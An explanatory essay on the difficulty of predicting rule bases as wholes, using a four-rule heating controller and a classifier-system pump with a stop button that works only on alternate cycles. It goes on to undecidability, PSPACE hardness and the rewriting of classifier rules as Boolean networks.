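# Why simple rules are hard to understand in combination: knowledge representation in classifier systems and other rule bases

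## What is a rule-based system, and what would it mean to understand one?

A rule-based system is a computer program that stores knowledge as IF-THEN rules. When a rule's condition holds, the system draws a conclusion, posts a message or takes an action. The logician Emil Post proposed such systems in 1943 as a general model of computation. From the 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence used them both to model how people think and to give programs the working knowledge of a chemist or a doctor. Today learning algorithms also extract rules from data. Rules are popular because someone who has never written a program can usually read a rule and say whether it makes sense. Predicting what a whole rule base (all the rules of one system, taken together) will do is much harder, and can be hard even with only four or five rules.

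### Four rules and a cold room

Besides its rules, a rule-based system has a working memory, a shared store of current facts, and an interpreter, a small general-purpose program that applies the rules to the facts. *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981), the handbook for a rule-based programming language, describes the interpreter's loop. The interpreter first matches every rule's condition against working memory. It then selects one of the matching rules, a step called conflict resolution, and carries out that rule's actions, which usually change working memory. The loop repeats until no rule matches.

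Take a house controller with four rules:

- HEAT: IF the room is cold and the heating is off, THEN turn the heating on.
- AIR: IF the air is stuffy and the window is shut, THEN open the window.
- SAVE: IF the window is open and the heating is on, THEN turn the heating off.
- SHUT: IF the air is fresh and the window is open, THEN shut the window.

Each of these rules makes sense. Suppose that on a winter morning the room is cold and stuffy, the heating is off and the window is shut. Suppose also that the interpreter resolves conflicts in the simplest way, by choosing the matching rule that is highest on the list.

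| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule selected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HEAT, AIR | HEAT | heating on |
| 2 | AIR | AIR | window open |
| 3 | SAVE | SAVE | heating off |
| 4 | HEAT | HEAT | heating on |
| 5 | SAVE | SAVE | heating off |
| 6 (the air is now fresh) | HEAT, SHUT | HEAT | heating on |
| 7 | SAVE, SHUT | SAVE | heating off |

SHUT matches from the sixth cycle on, but it does not fire while the room stays cold, because either HEAT or SAVE also matches and both are higher on the list. The heating therefore keeps switching on and off while the window stays open. None of the four rules describes this behaviour. Moving SHUT to the top of the list fixes it. So does adding "and the window is shut" to HEAT, though HEAT then contains knowledge that really belongs to SAVE. OPS5 has more elaborate selection strategies, which use a time tag on every fact to tell recent facts from old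 ones. The same four rules might behave differently under another strategy, so a reader has to keep the strategy in mind as well as the rules.

In an ordinary program, the sequence of statements, loops and subroutine calls mostly shows the order of events. In the heating example, only the conditions and the selection step decide what happens next. In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* (1977), Davis and King considered this perhaps the most fundamental trait of the design. No rule calls another, and one rule can affect another only by changing working memory. Since every rule can read that memory, whoever writes a rule has to think about how any other rule might respond to the changes it makes.

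Rules affect one another in four ways. In chaining, one rule's output satisfies another rule's condition, as when AIR opens the window and SAVE then matches. In competition, several rules match at once and conflict resolution lets only one act, which is why SHUT never closes the window. In override, a specific rule cancels a general one in an exceptional case, as a fifth rule would if it kept the heating off whenever the house was empty. Finally, the system can add up the conclusions of all matching rules, each a vote or a number, and output the total.

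These connections exist even if nobody writes them down. *The Framework of a Design Process Language* (2024) reports a term for this chaining, "implicit organization", because the links arise from the pattern of conditions and actions. A designer can also link rules explicitly with pointers. Someone reading a list of rules won't see the implicit links unless they look for them.

### Statements and instructions

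The heating rules are instructions, but other rule bases consist of statements. A logic program, written in a language such as Prolog or Datalog, contains sentences like "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z". That sentence is true or false whatever else the program contains. In the simplest logic programs, the order of the sentences doesn't affect what follows from them, although a bad order can make a Prolog interpreter's search loop forever. An instruction is neither true nor false. One can judge it only by whether obeying it at a given moment turns out well, and in the cold room that depends on the other three rules and their order.

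Rules that define something and rules that guide action look alike on paper, and *Operationalizing Declarative and Procedural Knowledge* (2017) describes confusion between them as widespread in cognitive science and computing. The term "production rule" adds to the confusion. Linguists use it for rules that define a grammar, while builders of expert systems use it for rules that guide action, and call a rule base of such instructions a production system. Davis and King give an example in which the same five rules do two jobs. The rules say that S becomes ABA, that A becomes A1 or 1, and that B becomes B0 or 0. If the interpreter starts from S and matches the left-hand sides, it generates strings made of some 1s, some 0s and some more 1s. If it matches the right-hand sides, it recognises such strings. Someone who had only the rules could not tell whether the program generates strings or recognises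 them.

Several researchers have tried to give production systems a logical meaning by translating them into logic programs. *Programming in logic without logic programming* (2016), which presents a language combining both kinds of rule, reviews several of these translations and finds none that performs destructive updates, in which an action overwrites an old fact. This gap matters, since the heating can flicker only because HEAT deletes the fact that the heating is off and SAVE puts it back. A system that only added conclusions from a finite set would eventually run out of new ones and stop.

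### The knowledge representation problem

Here, "the knowledge representation problem" means the problem of finding a form for knowledge that a machine can use, that a person can read, and in which the meaning of the whole is the sum of the meanings of its parts. Elsewhere in artificial intelligence, the phrase can cover anything from choosing a logic to encoding common sense.

IF-THEN rules are easy for machines to use and for people to read. Their rigid format even lets a program inspect its own rules. Davis and King explain that the interpreter in MYCIN, a medical expert system, looked through a rule's clauses before trying the rule and could skip it if working memory already contradicted one of them. It is harder to get from understanding the individual rules to understanding the whole system.

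Davis and King use the example of a program that Waterman wrote in 1974 to add two single-digit numbers. An ordinary procedure can do this in five short lines. It sets a counter to zero, then adds one to both the counter and the running total until the counter reaches the other number. Waterman's production system also starts with five entries, but one of its rules has a condition that amounts to "N has a value, and NN does not exist yet". The ordinary procedure doesn't need this test because it copies N into NN only once, near the top. An interpreter that re-examines everything on every cycle has no record that a step is finished, so the rule needs a condition that stops it from matching again. The order of the rules also matters, because the system cannot add if the last rule is moved to the front.

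The comparison puts the rule-based system at a slight disadvantage, because Waterman's system also stores its results as new rules (seven of them after working out 4 + 2). Davis and King grant that a version without this feature could be smaller. Still, they wrote that even for very simple tasks, a production system's overall behaviour "may not be at all evident from a simple review of its rules". That seems right, judging by the cold-room example, which has no such feature.

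A dozen years later, the same complaint came up about classifier systems, a kind of rule-based system designed by John Holland in which rules read and post strings on a shared message list. Forrest and Miller (1989), in *Emergent Behaviors of Classifier Systems*, reported that researchers understood the individual components quite well but the aggregate poorly. Most knowledge of the whole came from trial and error or from careful experiments on small sets of rules. Forrest and Miller added that a single concept may be spread over many rules, each of which also takes part in several other concepts. If such a system came to represent "cooperation" in this way, no single rule would contain the idea, so a person could read every rule correctly and still miss it.

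### Reading, explaining, predicting

People who call a rule base interpretable may have any of three tasks in mind. The first is reading a single rule, such as SAVE, which turns the heating off when the window is open. The second is explaining one decision, such as why the heating went off in the third cycle, and quoting SAVE with the two facts that matched it is enough for this. The third is predicting what the system will do over all inputs, or global interpretability. A householder would need this to know in advance that the window could stay open all winter. *Learning and Programming in Classifier Systems* (Belew and Forrest, 1988) already listed comprehensibility, explanation and predictability as separate issues.

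The machine-learning literature mostly uses different distinctions. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) discusses simulatability, meaning that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies models by simulatability, along with decomposability (each component makes sense separately) and algorithmic transparency (the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny). Decomposability is close to reading one rule. Simulatability is harder to place, because someone who can work out the output for any given input has still not surveyed all the inputs.

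*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) comes closer to the division by task, because it separates understanding the whole model from understanding its parts and from explaining individual predictions. It also gives the size of a model that a person of normal cognition can simulate, a decision tree of depth two with four leaves. Written as rules, this tree is the same size as the heating example, with four rules of two conditions each, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard a rule base is to follow. The tree is easy because its branches exclude one another, so only one applies to each input, and because its answer to one input does not alter the next input.

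The common view that rule-based models are transparent by design has much to support it. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, place systems that learn their rules among the transparent models and note their high reputation for interpretability. They had in mind an assistant for factory operators, who may want to see only the rules whose conditions match the machine in front of them. The system can also show the operator the past examples behind each of those rules. Davis and King add that a reader of a production system can at least learn what knowledge it may contain, even without seeing how it works, whereas an ordinary program often buries its knowledge of the subject in procedure. A modeller can also keep rule sets short. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*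 (2025) measures complexity as the summed length of all the rules and caps it. By that measure, "IF (A AND B) OR (C) THEN D=1" scores three. The measure is sensible when all the rules lead to the same conclusion, as they do there, because no rule can contradict another.

The doubt is whether any of this goes beyond reading one rule. (Even that can fail. Davis and King mention MYCIN rules of the form "if A and B both seem true, that is more evidence for A", where the clause about A is present only to stop the program from asking about B, a very rare condition, when nobody suspects A.)

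Quoting a rule explains a decision if that rule alone produced it. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) counted how often rules with different predictions overlap, meaning that a single input can satisfy both. About half of such pairs overlapped in the rule sets learned by a program called Orange, and almost all did in those learned by another, Boomer. The overlap in Boomer is by design, since its accuracy comes from many rules that correct one another, but it makes finding an explanation computationally hard.

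*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) found related difficulties in three methods, RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS, after fitting each to five datasets. Rules about the same features may match together and push the answer in opposite directions, so no single rule gives the model's conclusion. Rules may also nest. For example, one rule might add something for patients over 40 and another might add more for those over 50, so their contributions accumulate with no clear boundary. The paper analyzed the fitted models, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that these difficulties burden a human reviewer.

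On predicting behaviour over all inputs, Lipton's paper concluded that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", because an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise says that a system with too many rules is not simulatable, however simple the rules, but that a neural network with a single unit is. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) agrees about large rule sets and notes that decision trees are usually considered transparent and random forests opaque. A random forest is just a collection of decision trees whose answers the program combines.

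## How do the rules of a classifier system act on one another?

In the cold room, the interpreter picked only one rule on each cycle. A classifier system lets many rules act at once, but each can only post a short string of 0s and 1s on the shared message list. The design contains very little besides interaction, so it is useful for studying how readable rules become hard to follow.

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed the design in 1976, and he and Judith Reitman built the first working version, CS-1, in 1978. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes their test of it in a simulated maze with seven locations. An internal value determined whether the system should go left or right, so what it sensed at a given location wasn't enough to determine the correct move. CS-1 let one rule act per cycle. Holland's revised framework,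 set out in 1980 and again in 1986, became the standard. It let several rules post messages at once and let a condition require that a message be absent. Holland meant the system to learn its rules, using a procedure called the bucket brigade to score them and a genetic algorithm to breed new ones, but the rules interact in the same way if a person writes them and they never change.

### Messages, conditions and the list

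A message is a fixed-length string of 0s and 1s. A condition has the same length but may also contain the symbol #, which accepts either digit. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) gives the example of the message 10011, which satisfies the conditions 1#### and 10#11 but neither 0#### nor 10111. A condition with more #s is more general, so 1#### accepts sixteen messages while 10#11 accepts only two.

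A rule pairs one or two conditions with a message to post. In their patent *Method of controlling a classifier system*, Holland and Burks (1989) preferred rules with two conditions and allowed the second to be negated, so that it holds only when no message on the list matches it. The message to post may also contain #, in which case the rule copies the digit in that position from the message it matched. *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, by Bull and Kovacs, describes a rule with condition 1#1 and message 0#0, which posts 000 when it matches 101.

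Whoever connects the system to the world decides what the strings mean. Detectors turn outside events into messages, and effectors turn certain messages into actions. Each cycle begins when the detectors add their messages to the list. Every rule then checks its conditions against every message on the list. The interpreter clears the list, and the rules whose conditions were met post their messages for the next cycle. A message thus lasts for one cycle unless some rule posts it again. Holland compares the list to a television picture, which needs constant refreshing.

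Rules have no addresses, so a message isn't sent to any particular rule. All the rules read the same message list at the same moment, so their written order doesn't matter. This removes one of the difficulties of the cold room, where moving SHUT to the top changed the result.

A list has limited room, and if more rules match than it can hold, they compete. In a paper on the bucket brigade in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, edited by Grefenstette (1985), Holland gives each matching rule a bid:

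bid = constant × specificity × strength

Specificity is the number of positions in the condition that are not #, and strength is a score for how useful the rule has been. The rules with the highest bids post their messages. Holland and Burks preferred a lottery weighted by the bids, so that a rule with a low bid sometimes posts its message.

As long as there is room for their messages, though, the system doesn't have to choose between rules. Holland counted this as an advantage of the design: "There is no danger of internal conflict between rules", because an extra active rule just adds a message. Rules can indeed post messages without conflict, but the added message may not be harmless.

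### Four rules and two buttons

Suppose that a pump has a start button and a stop button. Pressing start puts the message 001 on the list for one cycle, and pressing stop does the same with 010. The pump runs during any cycle in which 111 is on the list. Four rules connect the buttons to the pump:

- R1: IF 001 (start) is on the list, THEN post 100.
- R2: IF 100 is on the list, THEN post 101.
- R3: IF 101 is on the list and 010 (stop) is not, THEN post 100.
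- R4: IF 10# is on the list, THEN post 111 (act).

Assume for now that the list has room for everything. Someone presses start at cycle 0, stop at cycle 3, and stop again at cycle 6.

| Cycle | Message list | Rules that match | Posted for the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 (start) | R1 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | R2, R4 | 101, 111 |
| 2 | 101, 111 | R3, R4 | 100, 111 |
| 3 | 100, 111, 010 (stop) | R2, R4 | 101, 111 |
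| 4 | 101, 111 | R3, R4 | 100, 111 |
| 5 | 100, 111 | R2, R4 | 101, 111 |
| 6 | 101, 111, 010 (stop) | R4 | 111 |
| 7 | 111 | none | nothing |

The start message is gone by cycle 1, yet the pump would run for ever if nobody pressed stop. R2 turns 100 into 101, R3 turns 101 back into 100, and whichever of the two is on the list, R4 posts 111. In effect the system remembers that someone pressed start. No rule mentions remembering, and neither R2 nor R3 could do it alone, since every message disappears after one cycle. (One can also treat each possible message as a switch that is on or off, which turns the four rules into a small Boolean network.)

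Pressing the stop button at cycle 3 has no effect. R3 is the only rule with a condition about stopping, and it can act only when 101 is on the list, which happens on even cycles. On odd cycles the list contains 100, which R2 passes along whether or not there is a stop message. By the next cycle, when R3 could act, the stop message is gone. An operator who pressed stop at random moments would therefore find that it worked about half the time.

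Pressing start a second time is harmless on an even cycle, because R1 posts the same 100 that R3 is already posting, but on an odd cycle it changes the system permanently. The next table shows the same pump with a second start at cycle 3 and stop messages at cycles 6 and 7.

| Cycle | Message list | Rules that match | Posted for the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100, 111, 001 (start) | R1, R2, R4 | 100, 101, 111 |
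| 4 | 100, 101, 111 | R2, R3, R4 | 101, 100, 111 |
| 5 | 100, 101, 111 | R2, R3, R4 | 101, 100, 111 |
| 6 | 100, 101, 111, 010 (stop) | R2, R4 | 101, 111 |
| 7 | 101, 111, 010 (stop) | R4 | 111 |
| 8 | 111 | none | nothing |

From cycle 4 on, 100 and 101 are on the list together, and each replaces the other on every cycle. A single stop message can no longer stop the pump, whenever it arrives. It keeps R3 from posting 100, but R2 posts 101 on the same cycle, and R3 restarts the alternation on the next. Two stop messages stop the pump if they are one, three or any other odd number of cycles apart. If they are two cycles apart, the pump keeps running because the second message arrives when only 100 is on the list.

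The pump was already running, so it looks the same from the outside after the second start. But someone who had worked out by trial that stop succeeds on even cycles would now find that it never does.

If space on the message list is limited, pressing start a second time can switch the pump off, and pressing stop can switch it back on. Suppose the list has room for only two messages besides those from the buttons, all four rules have equal strength, and the highest bids win. After one start the pump runs as before, since the rules never post more than two messages at once. After a second start on an odd cycle, three rules bid for two places. R4 loses because the # in its condition makes its bid the lowest. The same thing happens on every later cycle, so the list keeps holding 100 and 101 and the pump stays off until someone presses stop. That silences R3 for one cycle, which frees a place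 for R4, and the pump starts.

### Which rule is at fault?

R3 works correctly, although it is the obvious rule to suspect because no other rule mentions the stop message. It drops a 101 whenever it has one to pass on and the stop message is present, but at cycle 3 it had no 101 to drop.

R2 is a more likely candidate for the faulty rule, because it passed the message along at cycle 3 while the stop message was on the list. If one adds "and 010 is not on the list" to R2, a single stop message works on any cycle, even after two starts. A programmer would probably make this reasonable repair. One could just as well delete R2 and have R3 read 100 instead of 101, so that R3 reposts the message it has just read. That also fixes everything, but it implies that the problem was R2's presence, not what it did. Or one could leave all four rules alone and build a stop button that sends its message for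 two cycles in a row, which always works, whether there was one start or several. Adding "and nothing of the form 10# is on the list" to R1 would make a second start harmless, but the stop button would still fail on odd cycles.

These repairs locate the fault in R2, the pairing of R2 with R3, the button, or (for part of the trouble) R1, and none of them is mistaken. A message takes two cycles to go round the loop, but a stop message lasts for only one. That mismatch is the fault, if one wants to call it that, and it isn't in any rule, so finding the easiest place to make a repair doesn't identify a rule that was wrong.

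The rules alone also don't determine what counts as a fault. With R2 repaired, pressing both buttons on the same cycle leaves the pump running, because R1 does not check for the stop message. The pump's owner may or may not want that. Holland, who used the classifier system as his formal model of complex adaptive systems, wrote that one cannot study the parts of such systems and then add up their behaviours, because the interactions need study as well. He had economies and immune systems in mind, but the same is true of these four rules.

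Forrest and Miller saw an advantage in how little can go wrong when someone changes such a program. They pointed out that in most programming languages one misplaced character can alter a program's behaviour dramatically, whereas almost any combination of classifier rules is a legal program. But one misplaced character can also dramatically alter what a classifier program does, even if the program is still legal. If R4's condition is changed from 10# to 1##, the rule also matches its own message, 111, and the pump, once started, would run for ever, whatever anyone did with the stop button.

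Negated conditions seem particularly easy for human readers to get wrong. To shut down a repeating process, Holland and Burks recommend much the same device as R3, a rule with a negated condition that forms an essential link in the process. They then write in their patent that the process stops when the special message is absent. But by their own definition, a negated condition holds when the message is absent, so the message's arrival should stop the process. This looks like a slip of the pen, but they were describing a single rule in a design they knew as well as anyone.

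### Tags and exceptions

Holland did not expect people or learning algorithms to make much progress with an unorganised set of rules, and he described two ways to structure one. One is the tag, a string of digits that groups a message with certain others, which Holland likens to the header on an internet message. Rules that post and read messages with the same tag form a module, and replacing a digit with # in the tag part of a condition lets more messages activate the module. Holland and Burks mention tags that distinguish input, internal and output messages, and others that act as pointers in a network or activate a cluster of rules, like a subroutine call.

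The pump's rules already use tags. Both button messages begin with 0, and both messages in the loop begin with 10. R4 matches only the 10, whatever the last digit is, so the pump runs on every cycle rather than every other one. Tags like these help a reader considerably. Anyone who searches the rules for 10 will find the loop, whereas the implicit links in the cold room can't be found this way.

But a tag is only a convention. The rule from Bull and Kovacs that turns 1#1 into 0#0 was harmless when it matched 101. When it matches 111, it posts 010, which R3 can't distinguish from a press of the stop button. Added to the other four rules, it would shut the pump off after four cycles even if nobody pressed stop. Tags also don't show timing, so someone who had correctly identified R2, R3 and R4 as the module that keeps the pump running might still not notice that the stop button works only on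 even cycles.

Holland's other device is the default hierarchy, a general rule together with the specific rules that override it. Take a door controller that reads five-digit messages. The leading 1 means that somebody is at the door, and each of the other digits is 1 if a certain warning sign is present. The door should open unless all four signs are present at once. Two rules are enough:

- IF 1####, THEN open the door.
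- IF 11111, THEN keep it shut.

When all four signs are present, both rules match and give the door conflicting instructions, and their bids decide between them. The exception rule has specificity five and the default rule has specificity one, so with equal strengths the exception bids five times as much and controls the door. In his paper in the volume edited by Grefenstette, Holland justifies this preference with the rough assumption that a rule requiring more information is more likely to be relevant to the situation. An exception can have its own exceptions, which can have exceptions in turn.

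Overriding reduces the number of rules. Without it, the system would need four rules in place of the default, each opening the door when a particular sign is missing (10###, 1#0##, 1##0# and 1###0), for a total of five rules instead of two. The saving would be greater in a larger problem. However, the default rule, unlike those five, is not correct on its own. Someone who reads "if anybody is at the door, open it" learns what the system does in fifteen cases out of sixteen, but not that there is an exception. The text of the two rules also doesn't determine which one wins, because a rule's bid depends on its strength as well. If the default rule became more than five times as strong as the exception, the door would open for everybody.

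### Why Holland wanted rules that depend on one another

A system can avoid the problem in the pump example entirely if its rules go directly from input to output and never read one another's messages. Forrest and Miller call this a stimulus/response system, but Holland had reasons for wanting rules to do more than this.

The simplest reason is that a stimulus/response system can use only what its detectors currently report. When no button message is present, the pump must behave differently depending on what happened earlier. A message beginning with 10 represents what the detectors no longer report, that somebody pressed start and nobody has pressed stop since. This message is a tiny internal model, and like any model it can be wrong, as it was after the ignored stop message at cycle 3.

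The conference volume edited by Grefenstette also describes a classifier system that did well without a message list. Stewart Wilson, another early builder of classifier systems, simulated an animal that looked for food in a grid of trees and sensed only the eight squares around it. Moving at random, it would have needed about 41 steps to find food. After 8,000 trials it needed between four and five, which is impressive for a system with no memory. Wilson put the best possible figure at 2.2. When all eight squares were empty, however, the input was the same everywhere, and Wilson compared the animal's position to being in thick fog. A system with a message list could at least have recorded where it had just been.

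Reuse was another reason, and probably the most important one to Holland. He wanted groups of rules to serve as building blocks for unforeseen situations, so that the system would not need a separate rule for each. His biological example is the citric acid cycle, a loop of eight interacting proteins found in every aerobic organism from bacteria to elephants. His conference paper describes a plan for going home, in which a general rule stays active from departure to arrival while more detailed rules come and go according to where the car is and which errands remain. (R4 resembles the general rule on a small scale, since it matches for as long as the loop keeps going.) The detailed rules can also take part in other plans.

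Combining rules can greatly reduce the number a system needs. Ten rules that can each be active or inactive independently allow 1,024 combinations. Forrest and Miller argued that any realistic problem has more input-output pairs than a system could store individually, so efficiency alone requires a more abstract representation. But a person who wants to know what the ten rules will do has to consider the same 1,024 combinations. Because a small rule base covers many situations by combining its rules, nobody can learn what a rule does by looking at only one situation.

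This is also the source of the distributed concepts that Forrest and Miller described. In the pump, R2 and R3 jointly represent the concept "running", and deleting either would destroy it. R3 is also the only rule that lets the system stop, while R2 provides half of the system's memory and causes it to miss half of the stop messages. Labelling R3 "the stop rule" would describe only one of its two functions. Similarly, the full meaning of a concept in a default hierarchy consists of the default together with all the rules that qualify it, and Forrest and Miller point out that any of those rules may belong to several hierarchies. A reader can work this out by hand for four rules, but with four hundred would first have to discover which groups of rules form a unit, because nothing in the rule base marks them.

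Forrest and Miller say that one attraction of high-level concepts is that an outside observer could understand what the system has learned. They also warn that distributed representations are hard to recognise, "especially in classifier systems". Both can be true, since a group of rules may be easy to follow once somebody has identified it.

In practice, the question hardly arose for learned systems. Forrest and Miller knew of no learning classifier system that had demonstrably manipulated high-level symbols except in the most artificial situations, and they reported that it had been hard to design ones that could follow long chains of reasoning. The difficulty apparently lay in the learning algorithms rather than in the rules and messages. Forrest had already proved that rules and messages are computationally complete in one sense, and had shown that they suit problems that need deep reasoning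 and elaborate data structures, so a person could write a program that reasoned this way.

Interest waned, and Bull recounts that tags and default hierarchies have almost disappeared from modern systems. Wilson left the message list out of his simulated animal in 1985, and in 1994 he left out both the list and the bidding from a simplified design called ZCS. Bull and Kovacs quote his reason, to "increase understandability and performance". He achieved both to a fair extent by removing the means by which one rule could trigger another inside the system. The pump would not work in ZCS because R2 and R3 would have nowhere to post 100 and 101.

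## Can the behaviour of interacting rules be predicted without running them?

Tracing the pump cycle by cycle exposed its faulty stop button, but each trace covered only one sequence of button presses. Someone responsible for the pump would want to work out from the rules what happens under every possible sequence. This is possible for the pump and many other small rule bases, but mathematicians proved long ago that no method works for every rule base.

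### What no method can do

The proof concerns rule bases whose working memory can grow without limit. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, showed how little a machine needs in order to compute anything that any computer can. Two counters are enough, each able to hold any whole number, together with a finite list of numbered steps. A step either adds one to a counter or, if the counter is above zero, subtracts one. If the counter is already at zero, the machine jumps to a different step. Such steps translate directly into rules:

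- IF the step is 5 and the first counter is above zero, THEN subtract one from it and set the step to 6.
- IF the step is 5 and the first counter is zero, THEN set the step to 9.

These rules are about as easy to read as rules can be. Yet a general method for deciding whether a rule base of this kind ever stops would also decide whether any computer program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If some test always gave the right result, one could write a program that applies the test to its own text, loops forever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "loops". The test would be wrong about this program in either case, so no such test can exist.

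Other questions about the rules are just as hard. Suppose someone adds an alarm rule that matches only when all the other rules have finished. The alarm will go off if and only if the original rules stop, so no general method can determine whether it will go off either.

The theorem still allows proofs about particular rule bases, and automatic tests can often establish that a given rule base stops. The cold room is an easy case because it has only four facts (whether the room is cold, the air is stuffy, the heating is on and the window is open). These allow sixteen states, which one could check in a few minutes.

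A classifier system resembles the cold room in this respect, because its messages have a fixed length. Stephanie Forrest proved in her 1985 doctoral thesis that classifier systems are computationally complete. Forrest and Miller call this "one form" of completeness and attribute it to the performance element, meaning the rules and messages without the learning algorithms. The proof cannot mean that a classifier system with a fixed set of possible messages has the full power of Minsky's machine, because such a system cannot store a number of unlimited size. *Using a classifier system to simulate a Turing machine* (Hilton, 1990) makes the comparison with Turing's own model of a computer. That model has an endless tape, so a classifier system can match it completely only if something in the system can also grow without limit.

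A fixed classifier system can compute any function with finitely many possible inputs. Farmer (1990), in *A Rosetta Stone for Connectionism*, which compares classifier systems with neural networks and two other kinds of model, adds that the necessary rules must be present and have suitable strengths. This works because a negated condition provides NOT, two rules that post the same message provide OR, and one can build every other logical function from those two.

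A system with finitely many states must also eventually return to an earlier state if it receives no input and does not choose among its rules at random. From then on it repeats itself. So in principle one could answer every question about its behaviour by running it from every possible state until it repeats.

In practice there are too many states to check. If each of N messages can be present or absent, the list has 2^N possible states, which for N = 100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer checking a billion states per second would take about 40 trillion years. Even short messages can create this problem, since seven binary digits allow 128 different messages. Farmer notes that only a small subset of the possible messages may ever occur. Limiting the length of the list also helps. With 100 possible messages and room for ten, there are about 19 trillion possible lists, which a large computer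 could check.

The system may also take a very long time to repeat itself. Forrest and Miller point out that a finite system cannot strictly be chaotic, but that one can treat it as chaotic if it has a great many states and its shortest cycle is about as long as their number. A rule base that used 40 of its messages as the digits of a binary counter would go through about a trillion states before it returned to the first. (Anyone who knew that it was a counter could predict it without effort, so a long cycle isn't always a sign of obscurity.)

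For the worst rule bases, nobody knows a way to predict behaviour that is fundamentally better than running the rules through their states one at a time. Computer scientists have studied this problem in Boolean networks, which are sets of on-off switches where each switch's next position depends on the present positions of some of the others. Deciding whether a network that starts in one given state will ever reach another is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of switches. Even deciding whether a network has any state that it never leaves is NP-complete, meaning that one can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

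### From rules to equations

Most rule bases are not worst cases, and the pump certainly isn't. Forrest and Miller's method rewrites a classifier system as a Boolean network. Each possible message becomes a node, which is on when the message is on the list. Together, the rules that can post a message form its node's Boolean function, which determines whether the node will be on in the next cycle. The network therefore behaves exactly as the rules do.

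For the pump, let A stand for the message 100, B for 101 and PUMP for 111, while START and STOP stand for the two button messages. R1 and R3 are the only rules that post 100. R1 needs the start message, and R3 needs 101 and the absence of the stop message, so A comes on if either of these holds. Only R2 posts 101, and it needs 100. R4 posts 111 whenever it finds 100 or 101. This gives three equations:

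- next A = START or (B and not STOP)
- next B = A
- next PUMP = A or B

The equations contain the same information as the four rules, but they group it by result. Someone who wants to know why the pump is running can look up PUMP and work backwards, whereas with the rules they would have to check each one to see whether it posts 111.

No rule reads 111, so one can ignore PUMP for now. If nobody touches the buttons, the other two equations reduce to next A = B and next B = A, and the two nodes swap values on every cycle. If they start either both off or both on, they stay that way. If only one is on, the network alternates between A and B. These are the network's three attractors, which are states, or repeating cycles of states, that a system settles into and stays in unless something disturbs it. The pump is off in one of them and runs in the other two.

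Putting the buttons back into the equations shows how the network moves between attractors:

| Nodes on now | Next, no button | Next, start pressed | Next, stop pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | A | neither |
| A | B | A and B | B |
| B | A | A | neither |
| A and B | A and B | A and B | B |

The fault is in the last column. A running pump stops only if the stop message arrives when B alone is on. When A alone is on, pressing stop leads to B alone, which would have come next anyway, so the press has no effect. When both are on, pressing stop also leads to B alone, which moves the pump from one running attractor to the other, so a second press works only if it comes an odd number of cycles later.

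The traces showed particular cases of this behaviour. The table covers every sequence of single presses, because A and B have no other states. Pressing both buttons at once has the same effect as pressing start. Researchers who study learned models call this global interpretability, and for the pump it takes three equations and sixteen table entries.

The equations also make it easy to check a repair. If R2 also requires the stop message to be absent, the second equation becomes next B = A and not STOP. One press of stop then turns off both A and B, whatever they were before. Changing R4's condition from 10# to 1## produces next PUMP = A or B or PUMP, so PUMP stays on permanently once it comes on. Forrest and Miller call this freezing, meaning that part of a network becomes locked in one state and changes elsewhere no longer affect it.

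Adding a rule can also remove attractors. The rule that turns 1#1 into 0#0 lets the pump's own message trigger a stop message. With this rule added, the network has only one attractor when the buttons are at rest, and in it everything is off.

All this assumes that the list has room for every message. If it has room for only two, R4 loses the bidding whenever R2 and R3 both match, and with no button pressed the third equation becomes "next PUMP = A or B, but not both", even though none of the rules has changed. Forrest and Miller thought the Boolean-network model needed only a slight modification to accommodate strengths. That may be true of the mathematics, but the change makes the model harder to understand than it sounds. Farmer suggests picturing the limit on the list as an extra unit with connections to and from every node. Whether a message gets posted can then depend on every other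 message, so the equations are no longer short. A lottery among the bids would make prediction harder still, since the equations would give only probabilities.

### Three rules, five connections

Farmer's own translation also turns the messages into nodes, but it treats the rules as connections between them, so counting connections measures how much a rule contains. A rule with no # stands for one connection, and each # doubles the number, so a rule with n #s stands for 2^n connections. R4 stands for two, and a rule with ten #s would stand for 1,024.

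The # in the posted part of a rule, which copies a digit from the matching message, has a similar effect. Farmer's example is a rule that turns 0# into 1#. It is equivalent to two plain rules, one that turns 00 into 10 and one that turns 01 into 11, even though it seems to carry information forward. He credits Miller and Forrest with first pointing out that this copying is just a compact way to write down a network. A rule base is a compressed description, which keeps the rules short enough to read, but a reader has to expand them to see which can trigger which.

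Farmer illustrates this with the exclusive-or function, which gives 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Three rules are enough, and because of their #s they make five connections among four nodes. The system runs until the messages on the list stop changing, and the attractor it has reached gives the answer. Farmer acknowledges this is an unusual way to use a classifier system. He also describes a solution with four rules, one for each pair of inputs, which always takes a single step. Anybody could verify the four-rule version at a glance, whereas verifying the three-rule version requires following numerical weights through a network.

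### Rule bases taken at random

Writing out equations by hand is impractical for a thousand messages. Forrest and Miller hoped instead to learn something about large rule bases from a few overall figures, such as the number of rules and the share of #s, without considering what any particular rule was about. They could draw on research into randomly connected Boolean networks. The main properties of such networks are the number and length of their state cycles, how much of the network freezes, and how far a disturbance spreads. These depend on how many inputs each node has and on the form of its function.

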